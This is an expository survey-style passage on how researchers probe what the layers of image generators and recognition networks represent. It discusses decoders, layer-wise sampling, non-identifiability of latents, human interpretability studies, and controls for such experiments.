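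They used it mainly to study self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled photographs. Many of these networks learn to give similar codes to altered versions of the same picture, such as a cropped copy and a recoloured one. During training, a small network called the projector sits on top of the main network, or backbone, and the training objective applies only to the projector's output. Researchers usually discard the projector after training because the backbone's code works better for classification.

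Samples from the backbone's code closely resembled the original photograph, including the animal's pose and size. Samples from the projector's code kept the general subject but varied much more, and some showed a different class of object. To test for invariances, Bordes and colleagues altered the original photograph and checked whether the samples changed too. The backbone's code still contained the object's scale, the background colours and whether the picture was in colour, although training had encouraged invariance to such changes. The projector's code contained scale but seemed to have lost both kinds of colour information.

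Invariance therefore increased sharply in the last few layers. But linear classifiers identified the class of only 61 to 65 per cent of photographs from the projector's code, compared with 69 to 75 per cent from the backbone. The projector had become so invariant that it lost some information about the category as well as the details.

Bordes and colleagues also ran the samples back through each encoder and ranked 50,000 photographs by how close their codes were to each sample's. For four self-supervised networks, the original photograph had an average rank between 1.00 and 1.16, so it was almost always the closest. The average rank was 5.65 for a classifier trained with labels. Such a classifier gives photographs of the same class similar codes, so a small error in a sample can put its code closer to another photograph's than to the original's.

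The decoder can also show the order in which a network learns. After one pass through the training data, the decoder drew vehicles in similar colours from the code for a photograph of a parrot, so the code apparently contained little more than colour and texture. After five passes, the shapes were better defined.

### Detail supplied by the decoder

A decoder may fail to draw something that the layer contains. Bordes and colleagues gave their decoder the code of a segmentation mask, a picture that marks each kind of object in a street scene with its own flat colour, and it couldn't reproduce the mask. They then trained a second decoder on such masks, using codes from the same encoder, and it reproduced them almost exactly. The code therefore contained enough to reconstruct the mask, even though the encoder had learned only from ordinary photographs, and the first decoder failed because it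 hadn't learned to draw masks.

The opposite error, crediting a layer with detail that the decoder supplied, is harder to notice. A strong decoder has learned what photographs usually look like, so it replaces whatever the layer has lost with plausible detail. *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows a decoder turning a grey Christmas hat red when it works from the last layer of a recognition network. Someone who saw only the reconstruction would naturally conclude that the layer had recorded a red hat.

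That decoder, $D$, returns one image per code, so it would make the hat red every time. No decoder of this kind can avoid such errors, because

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x - D(h)\|^2 \;\ge\; V(x \mid h),$$

where $V(x \mid h)$ is the average variance among images with the same activations. If we draw ten samples from a decoder that represents the whole distribution, seven hats might be red, two green and one grey, and it would be clear that the colour didn't come from the layer. One realistic image is therefore weak evidence about a layer, however sharp it is.

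Even a feature that appears in every sample may come from the decoder. Suppose nearly all the horses in its training photographs stand on grass. If the layer recorded only "horse", the decoder would still draw grass every time, and we might think the layer had recorded the background too. Starting from a photograph of a horse on a beach would settle the question, because the samples would show sand only if the layer had recorded it. Bordes and colleagues did this kind of check more systematically by altering the original photograph.

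Single reconstructions can still be useful for comparing networks. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) compared two networks with the same architecture. SigLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, and SigLIP2 is also trained to write captions and fill in missing parts of pictures. For each network, they trained a decoder of the same design on 115,000 everyday photographs. They then used two other recognition networks to measure how similar the reconstructions were to the originals. SigLIP2's reconstructions scored significantly higher at all four image sizes tested, from 224 to 512 pixels across.

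Because the decoders shared a design and training set, they should have affected the results for both networks similarly. However, SigLIP learned from English-only captions and SigLIP2 from multilingual ones, so the extra tasks may not explain the whole difference. Allakhverdov and colleagues examined only the last layer and left a comparison of layers to future work.

They also found a way to confirm that a feature of a drawn image comes from the code rather than the decoder. They used 1,024 photographs, and copies with red and blue swapped, to calculate a fixed linear transformation that turns a photograph's code into the code of its swapped copy. When they applied it to the codes of new photographs, the decoder drew the photographs with red and blue swapped. Training on ordinary photographs would not lead the decoder to draw orange skies, so the colour must have come from the code.

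Images can also be recovered from a layer without a trained decoder. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) added noise to a layer's activations, then searched for an image that would reproduce the noisy activations, without using a generator trained on photographs. In the lower and middle layers of the classifier VGG19, they could recover the original image accurately even when the noisy activations had a correlation of only 0.3 with the original ones. The same was true of the lower to middle layers of DINOv2 and the lower layers of CLIP, which matches pictures with captions. They take this as evidence against the view that each successive layer simply discards detail. The highest layers tolerated less noise, so the result doesn't conflict with the varied samples that other researchers obtained from them.

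Random samples may also miss the most extreme changes that a network tolerates. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, searched for these directly in a ResNet. For an output unit that recognises cups, for example, they looked for images that kept its response about the same but differed as much as possible from a reference image, either in pixels or in an earlier layer's activity. The images changed mainly in brightness and contrast when the difference was measured in pixels, in texture when it was measured in a middle layer, and in pose when it was measured in a late layer. This suggests that later layers represent progressively more complex properties, and that the output unit's response is partly insensitive to all of them. But in the pixel test, the unit's response fell by an average of 34 per cent. The search also relied on a pretrained image generator,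 so it could find only images that the generator could draw.

### Borrowing a generator that already exists

A text-to-image system already contains a decoder for one layer. Its text encoder turns the prompt into a code, and a diffusion model draws an image from the last layer of that encoder. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, gave the diffusion model an earlier layer instead:

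$$x_\ell = \mathrm{Diff}\big(\mathrm{ln}(h_\ell)\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{ln}$ is the rescaling that the encoder normally applies to its last layer, and $\mathrm{Diff}$ is the unchanged diffusion model. They tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose text encoder is a version of CLIP, and Deep Floyd, which uses the language model T5. For each prompt, they generated images from every fourth layer, with four random starting points. People and an AI model then answered roughly 66,000 questions about what the images showed.

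For prompts that Deep Floyd eventually drew correctly, a single object usually appeared between layers 4 and 16, an object in the right colour between layers 16 and 20, and two objects in the right colours between layers 20 and 24. A cow was complete by layer 8 and a yellow dolphin by layer 16, but a pink snail with an orange donut was correct only at the last layer. Early layers often produced the right objects in the wrong relation. For "a cake on a cloud", layer 8 gave a cake decorated with a cloud.

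When the prompt named a rare animal, Deep Floyd's images from successive encoder layers showed first some animal, then one of the right broad kind, and finally the named species. In Stable Diffusion, the first meaningful image already resembled the final animal. The Deep Floyd result looks like a hierarchy from general to specific, the reverse of what one expects in an image classifier. However, the encoder receives the species name as input, so the information is present from the first layer. The diffusion model learned to read only the last layer, and if it can't interpret an earlier layer's code, it may draw a typical animal from its own training. Toker and colleagues therefore identified the layer at which information becomes readable to the diffusion model, which may be later than the layer at which the encoder first represents it.

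An extension to image encoders has the same limitation. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) used a diffusion model that draws images from the output of a 48-block CLIP image encoder. The images began to resemble the original photograph only at around layer 30. The later layers are computed entirely from the earlier ones, so the earlier layers must also contain the photograph in some form, and the diffusion model was probably unable to decode it.

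Takatsuki and colleagues also wanted to see what single attention heads contribute. (An attention head is a small component that moves information between parts of the image.) Drawing images directly from a head's output gave mostly similar pictures that didn't resemble the original, so they developed the Diffusion Steering Lens:

1. Run the encoder on an image of pure noise and record the output of every component.
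2. Replace the chosen head's output $a^*$ with $a^* + \alpha\,(a - a^*)$, where $a$ is its output for the real photograph and $\alpha$ is 100.
3. Hold all later components at the values they had for the noise image, so that only the head's direct effect reaches the end.
4. Let the diffusion model draw the result.

To check the pictures, Takatsuki and colleagues pasted an object such as a flower over photographs and asked another AI model which heads' pictures showed it. Removing the output of those heads moved the encoder's final code back towards that of the original photograph more than removing random heads from the same layers did. The pictures therefore reflect something the heads do. But multiplying a head's output by 100 pushes it far beyond its usual range, and the researchers acknowledge that steering may change the content and that the diffusion model can add artefacts.

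### Generating the deep layer first

Shi and colleagues turned layer-conditioned decoders into a complete image generator. They used DINOv3-L, a recognition network whose layers they number from 0 to 23. Given a class such as "golden retriever", their model generates the features of layer 23, uses those to generate the features of layer 7, and then converts layer 7 into pixels. A single network performs the first two steps. The model has the Markov structure of a stacked VAE, but the recognition network determines in advance what each layer represents.

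Shi and colleagues compared several versions after five passes through ImageNet. The last column shows the typical error per pixel, as a share of the full brightness range, when the decoder reconstructs real photographs from the final set of features in the sequence. These percentages are converted from their reported signal-to-noise ratios.

| Features generated before the pixels | Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) | Reconstruction error |
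|---|---|---|
| Layer 23, then layer 7 | 1.96 | about 3% |
| Layer 23 only | 2.65 | about 10% |
| Layer 7 only | 15.94 | about 3% |
| Layer 23, then 16, then 7 | 2.51 | about 3% |

The deep layer makes generation much easier, while the shallow one preserves the detail. The paper's measurements of the recognition network suggest why. The class explains 18.6 per cent of the variance of layer 23's features but only 4.2 per cent of layer 7's, so generating layer 7 directly from the class leaves almost all of layer 7's variance undetermined. A linear prediction from layer 23 explains 57.4 per cent of that variance, so the second step has at most 42.6 per cent to fill in.

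A linear classifier also identified the class much more accurately from layer 23's averaged features (77.7 per cent) than from layer 7's (23.2 per cent). Yet most of the variance in layer 23, the deepest layer, is unrelated to the class, so the layer holds much more information than the class alone.

This generator has the kind of abstract top layer that researchers had hoped to find in stacked VAEs, but that layer came from a recognition network. The generator's success shows that an abstract top layer is useful for generation, but not whether generative training alone would produce one. The model would also suit the redrawing test well, since generating layer 7 many times from the same layer 23 features would show which details the deepest layer does not determine. Shi and colleagues concentrated on image quality, speed and reconstruction instead.

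## What samples cannot show about abstraction

Some of the problems so far came from imperfect tools, such as a Markov chain that got stuck or a decoder that added its own detail. But even with a perfectly trained model and unlimited samples, we could still mistake a global feature for an abstract one, or treat a layer's meaning as a fact about the data when another training run would have given the layer a different meaning.

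### Global features and abstract features

A layer's distance from the image is a poor guide to how abstract its features are, and so is the size of the area they affect. Overall colour affects nearly every pixel, but both the ladder-shaped autoencoder of Zhao and colleagues and StyleGAN control it in the layers nearest the image. In StyleGAN's pictures of rooms, the layers furthest from the image control the layout and layers closer to the image control the type of room, even though the position of a wall corner is no more abstract than "bedroom".

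Invariance gives no reason to put either layout or room type higher in the hierarchy, because each can stay the same while the other changes. Layout is abstract in the sense that it stays the same while details change, as it did when Yang and colleagues turned living rooms into bedrooms. But room type is abstract in the same sense, since a bedroom remains a bedroom when seen from another corner.

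A feature might also count as more abstract if it explains why others occur together. Beds, pillows and bedside lamps tend to appear in the same photographs because the room is a bedroom, which puts "bedroom" above them. But the viewpoint similarly explains why the edges of the floor, ceiling and furniture line up, and the direction of the light explains why the shadows fall on the same side. This criterion puts all three above the features they explain, but it doesn't rank the three against each other. A stack of layers still has to put them in some order, and as in the ladder-shaped model of faces, that order may reflect only how hard each one is to draw. Testing whether "bedroom" sits above "pillow" would therefore be fairer to the hypothesis than testing whether it sits above the viewpoint.

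### Different latent variables, same samples

Suppose a decoder $G$ turns a standard Gaussian vector $z$ into an image. Choose any rotation $R$ of the latent space, so that $R^\top R = I$, and define a second model by

$$z' = Rz, \qquad G'(z') = G(R^\top z').$$

The density of a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions is $(2\pi)^{-d/2}\,e^{-\|z\|^2/2}$, which depends only on the length of $z$. Rotation changes neither lengths nor volumes, so $z'$ is also a standard Gaussian. The new decoder undoes the rotation, because $G'(z') = G(R^\top R z) = G(z)$, so the two models generate every image with the same probability. If the original decoder begins by multiplying $z$ by a weight matrix $W$, the new decoder uses $WR^\top$ instead and needs no extra layers or units.

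The dimensions no longer control the same features, though. Suppose one dimension of the first model controls a smile and another controls how far the head turns. After a rotation of 45 degrees, moving the first new dimension by 2 changes both the smile and the head turn by 1.4. A traversal would show two clean features in the first model and two mixtures in the second, although we couldn't tell the models apart from any number of ordinary samples.

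The same argument applies across layers. In a ladder-shaped autoencoder, the codes for all the layers form one long standard Gaussian vector. A rotation of this vector can mix the top code with the bottom one, or swap them if they are the same size. An unrestricted decoder could undo the rotation, but the ladder-shaped decoder generally can't, because its bottom code has too short a path to the image. So the layers stay distinct because of the restriction on the decoder, not because of the fit to the data.

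Even a model that keeps its layered form can have this problem. In the three-layer linear example, each layer's share of the variance depended on the coefficient between layers. But the brightness of the picture is Gaussian with variance 1 whatever the coefficient, so all these models generate the same distribution of pictures. We can give the top, middle and bottom layers any shares $t$, $m$ and $b$ of the variance by setting the squared coefficient between the middle and bottom layers to $1-b$, and the one between the top and middle layers to $t/(t+m)$.

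The redrawing test correctly shows a particular trained model's division of labour, but that division may be an accident of one training run. However, training can favour one set of axes even when the samples don't. The encoder of a VAE usually treats its errors in different dimensions as independent, and a rotation can make them dependent, which lowers the ELBO. How strong this effect is in practice is an empirical question.

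Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the problem isn't limited to Gaussians. For any latent vector with two or more independent continuous dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to mix the dimensions completely without changing the vector's distribution. One way is to convert each dimension to a Gaussian by matching percentiles, rotate, and convert back. The Laplace prior that Hu and colleagues used in RG-Flow rules out most plain rotations, but not this method.

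They then trained more than 12,000 VAEs on seven datasets with known factors, such as the shape and position of an object. They used six methods designed to give each factor its own dimension, six strengths for each method, and 50 random seeds. On average, the method explained 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the random seed. Quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error and the ELBO, didn't reliably identify the better models. These VAEs each had a single latent layer of ten dimensions, so the experiment doesn't show how much the roles of whole layers vary between runs. Those roles may be more stable, because the architecture restricts them more.

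### When the data do determine the hierarchy

The theorem covers every possible generative model, and real data may come from a more restricted kind. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Nonlinear Latent Hierarchical Models*, looked for restrictions that would make a hierarchy unique. In their models, each variable is a function of its parents and some independent noise. They proved that the observed data determine both the connections and the latent variables under several conditions, including these:

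- Each latent variable has at least two "pure" children, which have no other parent.
- No directed path leads from one child of a parent to another child of the same parent.
- One could calculate every latent variable and every noise term from the observed data.

The proof compares one observed variable with all the others. Any information they share must come from that variable's parents, so the comparison reveals the layer above.

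The usual layered models don't meet these conditions. If we treat each layer of a Markov stacked VAE as one variable, its only child is the layer below. If every layer also feeds into all the layers below it, the top layer is a parent of both the middle and bottom layers, but a directed path leads from the middle layer to the bottom one.

The guarantee also recovers each variable only up to an invertible function, so the dimensions within a variable can still be mixed. If one variable has two dimensions, one for a smile and one for a head turn, the recovered version could be rotated by 45 degrees, so that each dimension changes both. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) makes this objection to an earlier guarantee for nonlinear hierarchies, under which "eyes" and "nose" could stay mixed.

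*Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves a stronger result for concepts with a finite number of states, such as a dog's breed. Sizes, angles and lighting may still vary continuously, so the possible images for each combination of concepts form a continuous surface. The theorem assumes that an image determines all its latent variables. Surfaces for different combinations therefore never meet, and the surface an image lies on identifies its combination.

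Separating the concepts takes more assumptions. One could merge a variable for ten breeds and another for five backgrounds into one variable with 50 states without changing the images. The 2024 theorem rules this out by requiring variables to be split as far as possible. It also requires that no lowest-level concept affects a part of the image that lies entirely within the part affected by another lowest-level concept. Each of these concepts is then uniquely determined, apart from the names of its states.

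That last condition excludes some of the features that cause the most trouble in sampling studies. A choice between three colour schemes would affect every pixel, including those affected by any other concept. Lighting is continuous, and Kong and colleagues leave identifying continuous features to future work. They also propose that higher noise levels in a latent diffusion model correspond to higher-level concepts, but Pan and colleagues found no clean sequence of class, outline and edges in diffusion on ordinary VAE codes.

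More recent theorems extend this approach. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) shows that individual visual concepts can be identified level by level, starting with the most abstract, if the connections between them are sparse enough. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) proves a similar result for concepts in text, working upward from the observed data.

These theorems are the best answer to the rotation argument, because they show that a hierarchy can be a property of the data, not just of one model. But they apply only to models that satisfy the conditions and match the data distribution exactly. Convincing samples can't show that photographs of faces come from a hierarchy that satisfies these conditions, or that the trained model satisfies them.

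### What people can learn from a few pictures

People usually judge samples by looking at a few pictures and naming what they have in common. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested how well people do this with related pictures, the images that most strongly activate one feature of a classifier. They usually test whether people who have seen these images can predict how the feature will respond to new ones.

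Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants reference pictures for one feature and asked which of two new photographs excited it strongly. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. Participants were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic reference pictures made by activation maximisation, and 92 per cent of the time with ordinary photographs that excited the feature. With only one reference picture, accuracy fell to 65 and 73 per cent respectively.

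This experiment also offers some reassurance about hand-picked examples. Participants did only slightly better on features that researchers had selected as easy to interpret than on random ones, and the difference was not significant. But a feature can be easy to interpret without being typical of its layer. If only one dimension in twenty controls something a viewer would call high-level, a layer with 64 dimensions has an 84 per cent chance of containing at least two of them, which is enough for a figure showing two convincing traversals.

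People do worse when they have to predict which part of an image matters. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) covered different patches of a photograph and asked participants which version would activate a feature more. Participants got 60 per cent right without reference pictures, and between 66 and 68 per cent with any kind of reference picture. A person may therefore recognise the images that a feature responds to without knowing which property of those images causes the response.

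Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the simpler prediction test on 767 features from nine models. In most of the models, a layer's position didn't predict how well people could read its features. This is evidence against the worry that higher layers look more meaningful only because people read them better. The exceptions were two models trained on large collections of captioned images, whose later layers were easier to read. A viewer who found nothing recognisable in the early layers of such a model might conclude that they held only simple details, when they were just harder to read.

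The same experiment shows that extreme examples reveal little about ordinary ones. Participants' accuracy dropped sharply when the new photographs came from around the 99th percentile of a feature's responses instead of the very top. With synthetic reference pictures, accuracy fell close to chance.

If we know only which images give a unit its highest and lowest responses, we can't reliably predict its response to any other image, because many functions share the same maximum and minimum. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Don't trust your eyes*, and showed that it remains true even if we know that the function is convex or always rises with brightness.

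They also compared how a classifier processed synthetic pictures and photographs. In roughly the first two thirds of the classifier's layers, the activations for a synthetic "cat" differed from those for real cats about as much as the activations for an aeroplane or a pizza did.

Better pictures help somewhat. *VITAL* (2025) introduced synthetic pictures that match the statistics of real images more closely. In a study with 58 participants, descriptions of these pictures were considerably closer to the intended concept than descriptions of pictures from earlier methods. But better pictures don't answer the argument about maxima.

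Samples from a generative model avoid part of the problem because they show typical outputs instead of the single most extreme one. A good model's samples also resemble photographs, which gave participants the better results. Traversals are less safe because they can include extreme values. A standard Gaussian falls outside the range of a traversal from −3 to 3 less than 0.3 per cent of the time.

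Naming what changed is still difficult. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 377 people who were asked to describe features of six image-recognition networks in their own words and to point to where each feature would respond in a new image. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, but DINOv2 ranked last of the six networks on both pointing and agreement between descriptions. A viewer's certainty that the top layer controls "identity" is therefore weak evidence that it does.

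Of the six networks, those whose features responded to small, well-defined regions were the easiest to interpret. If this carries over to samples, people will be worst at interpreting the layers that change the whole image. But the evidence is mixed. Six networks are few for a correlation, and when Zimmermann and colleagues compared individual features in 2023, they found no reliable link between how concentrated a feature's response was and how well people could interpret it.

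The prediction test would be easy to adapt to samples. A participant would see twenty images made by redrawing one layer, and then two new pairs of images. The images in one pair would differ only in that layer's noise, and the images in the other only in another layer's noise. If participants couldn't tell which pair came from redrawing the same layer, any name they gave to the layer's role would be poor evidence of what the layer does.

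### Absolute abstraction

In *Absolute abstraction* (2024, latest version March 2026), Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues define abstraction by the statistics of a layer alone, so their definition doesn't depend on pictures or viewers. They argue that a layer becomes truly abstract only if the network is deep and its training data are broad.

They treat a layer as a string of $n$ binary features $s_1, \dots, s_n$, from the broadest to the most detailed. They then consider how the probabilities of these strings should change when the network has to describe a wider range of things with the same resources. The idea comes from the renormalisation group, a method that physicists use to find which properties of a system survive as they view it at larger and larger scales. Each round has three steps:

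1. Add a new, broader feature that is on half the time, independently of the others.
2. Make the state with no features on more common, by just enough to keep the layer's entropy the same at the end of the round.
3. Drop the most detailed feature.

If we repeat these steps, the probabilities converge to a distribution that further rounds leave unchanged, called a fixed point. It depends on the layer's entropy but not on the data. It consists of the $n$ broadest features of an infinitely long version of the Hierarchical Feature Model, which for $n$ features is

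$$h_n(s) = \frac{1}{Z_n}\,e^{-g\,m_s}.$$

Here $m_s$ is the position of the most detailed feature that is on, or 0 if none is. The constant $g$ sets how quickly detailed states become rare, and $Z_n$ makes the probabilities sum to one. With three features and $g = 1$, the probabilities are:

| Most detailed feature on | States | Probability of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 000 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
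| First | 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Second | 010, 110 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Third | 001, 011, 101, 111 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

Within each row, the broader features are completely random, so if the third feature is on, the first two are equally likely to be on or off. These features can't be ordinary parts of objects, because a part normally makes some objects more likely, as whiskers do for a cat. This structure is also quite unlike the hierarchies in the identification theorems, where certain eyes and fur occur together because of the breed.

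To compare a real layer with the model, Orientale Caputo and colleagues first swap the on and off labels of its units where necessary, so that the layer's most common state is the one with no features. They then search for the order of units and the value of $g$ that bring the layer closest to the model, and take the remaining Kullback–Leibler divergence as its distance from absolute abstraction. Twelve units have about 479 million possible orders, so the search has a lot of freedom to find a good match.

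The deep belief networks had ten hidden layers, from 500 units at the bottom to 5 at the top. The narrowest training set contained 60,000 shifted and rotated images of the digit 2. Broader ones contained all the digits, then clothing and handwritten letters as well, and finally small photographs. The measurements covered layers 5 to 9, with 100,000 samples from each. The layers' divergence from the model, per unit, generally fell as depth and breadth increased together. At a fixed depth, however, layers first moved closer to the model as the data became broader, then moved away from it. They approached the model more smoothly when the datasets were ordered so that each new one resembled the earlier ones.

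Layer width and training time changed along with depth and breadth in this experiment. The deeper layers mostly had fewer units. Each network started from the weights learned on the previous, narrower dataset, so the networks with the broadest data had trained the longest. Training time alone affects the result, since increasing it from 100,000 to a million passes made the layers collapse onto one or two states. One could separate the effects of training time and breadth by continuing to train a network on the narrow data for the same total time.

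A second experiment, with autoencoders, avoids some of these problems. The code always had 12 units, while the encoder and decoder each had between one and seven hidden layers. Training started from scratch for each dataset, and the results are averages over six runs. The codes came closer to the fixed point as the networks got deeper and as the data got broader, from the digit 2 alone to digits, letters and clothing together.

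This is better evidence for an effect of depth, although the deeper autoencoders began with weights copied from trained shallower ones and so had more training in total. The fitted $g$ also moved towards $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, where the fixed point becomes a uniform distribution over all states, so part of the codes' approach to the fixed point could mean only that they were becoming more random. Orientale Caputo and colleagues reply that the codes were still far from uniform. In the six-layer autoencoder with the broadest data, the ten most frequent states were also the ten most probable under the fixed point.

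### What the statistics leave out

Ignoring what the features depict can lead to serious misjudgments of abstraction. Suppose we gave every photograph a random 12-bit code drawn from the Hierarchical Feature Model. The codes would have a divergence of zero, which counts as perfect abstraction, yet the photographs whose codes start with 1 would have nothing in common. Most people would call a layer with one unit for each of ten equally common digits abstract, but its divergence from the closest Hierarchical Feature Model is about 3.2 nats, or 0.32 per unit.

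A decoder can generate good images while ignoring a layer. If a designer fixed that layer's prior to the Hierarchical Feature Model, the layer would score perfectly without affecting the images. Orientale Caputo and colleagues could answer that they mean the measure for networks that have learned structured data. They did check that their deep belief networks generated images resembling the training set, but that check doesn't rule out the problem.

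A deeper answer is that the independence from the data is intentional. In this view, the weights that turn a code into an image should hold what the features depict, and the code should record only how the data are organised. That is a coherent definition of abstraction, but it differs from staying the same while details change. We would still have to sample from a layer with the right statistics to find out whether it also stays the same in this way.

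The argument about breadth matters for sampling studies even if the measure doesn't. Many of these studies used models trained only on faces, only on digits or only on rooms. In a model of faces, "face" never varies, so a latent variable that represented it would not help the model fit the data. If the top layer controls pose, the cause may be the narrow dataset rather than a limit of layered models.

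### Controls for a sampling study

The most basic control is an untrained copy of the network. Geirhos and colleagues recall that many saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a classifier's decision, failed simple sanity checks. In a sampling study, one would resample each layer of a network with random weights and make the same variance maps as for the trained one. If the top layer of the untrained network also changes the whole image and the bottom layer changes small patches, the architecture produces that pattern. The untrained network's images will look like noise, so this control can test the size of a change but not its meaning. To test meaning, one can train the same architecture several times from different random weights and check whether each layer keeps its role.

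Researchers should test whether the order of the layers matters. If three layers were interchangeable, a score for abstraction would still rise at every step one time in six. A rise in a single three-layer model is therefore weak evidence, but the same rise in three independently trained models would happen by chance only once in 216 times. Shuffling the layer labels many times and recomputing the trend tests other scores in the same way. A consistent order could still come from the sizes of the layers, so some of the models should have those sizes rearranged.

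Raters should not know which layer produced the images they judge. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes recruiting 16 outside participants to reduce the authors' bias when judging whether features were interpretable. Raters don't need special training, since Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and lay people. In a sampling study, raters would see sets of images in random order and sort them from most to least abstract, using a definition written in advance. Some sets should be decoys in which all layers vary at once.

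Decoys are necessary because people can do better than chance without understanding the feature. Colin and colleagues repeated the two-photograph test with reference pictures that carried almost no information about the feature. Participants still chose correctly 60.0 per cent of the time for one network and 53.6 per cent for another. The first network had previously scored higher, 83 per cent against 80, but its improvement over this baseline was smaller.

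Researchers should choose their measures before they see any samples. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports that different scores don't always identify the same models as disentangled. With six independent scores and a 5 per cent chance of a false positive on each, at least one would give a false positive 26 per cent of the time. For that study, Locatello and colleagues fixed their methods, strengths and number of seeds in advance, and added no settings after seeing the results. In their 2021 study, Zimmermann and colleagues also decided beforehand which participants to exclude. For a test of layers, the plan should state which meaning of "abstract" is being tested, which features should stay the same when each layer changes, and what result would count against the hypothesis.
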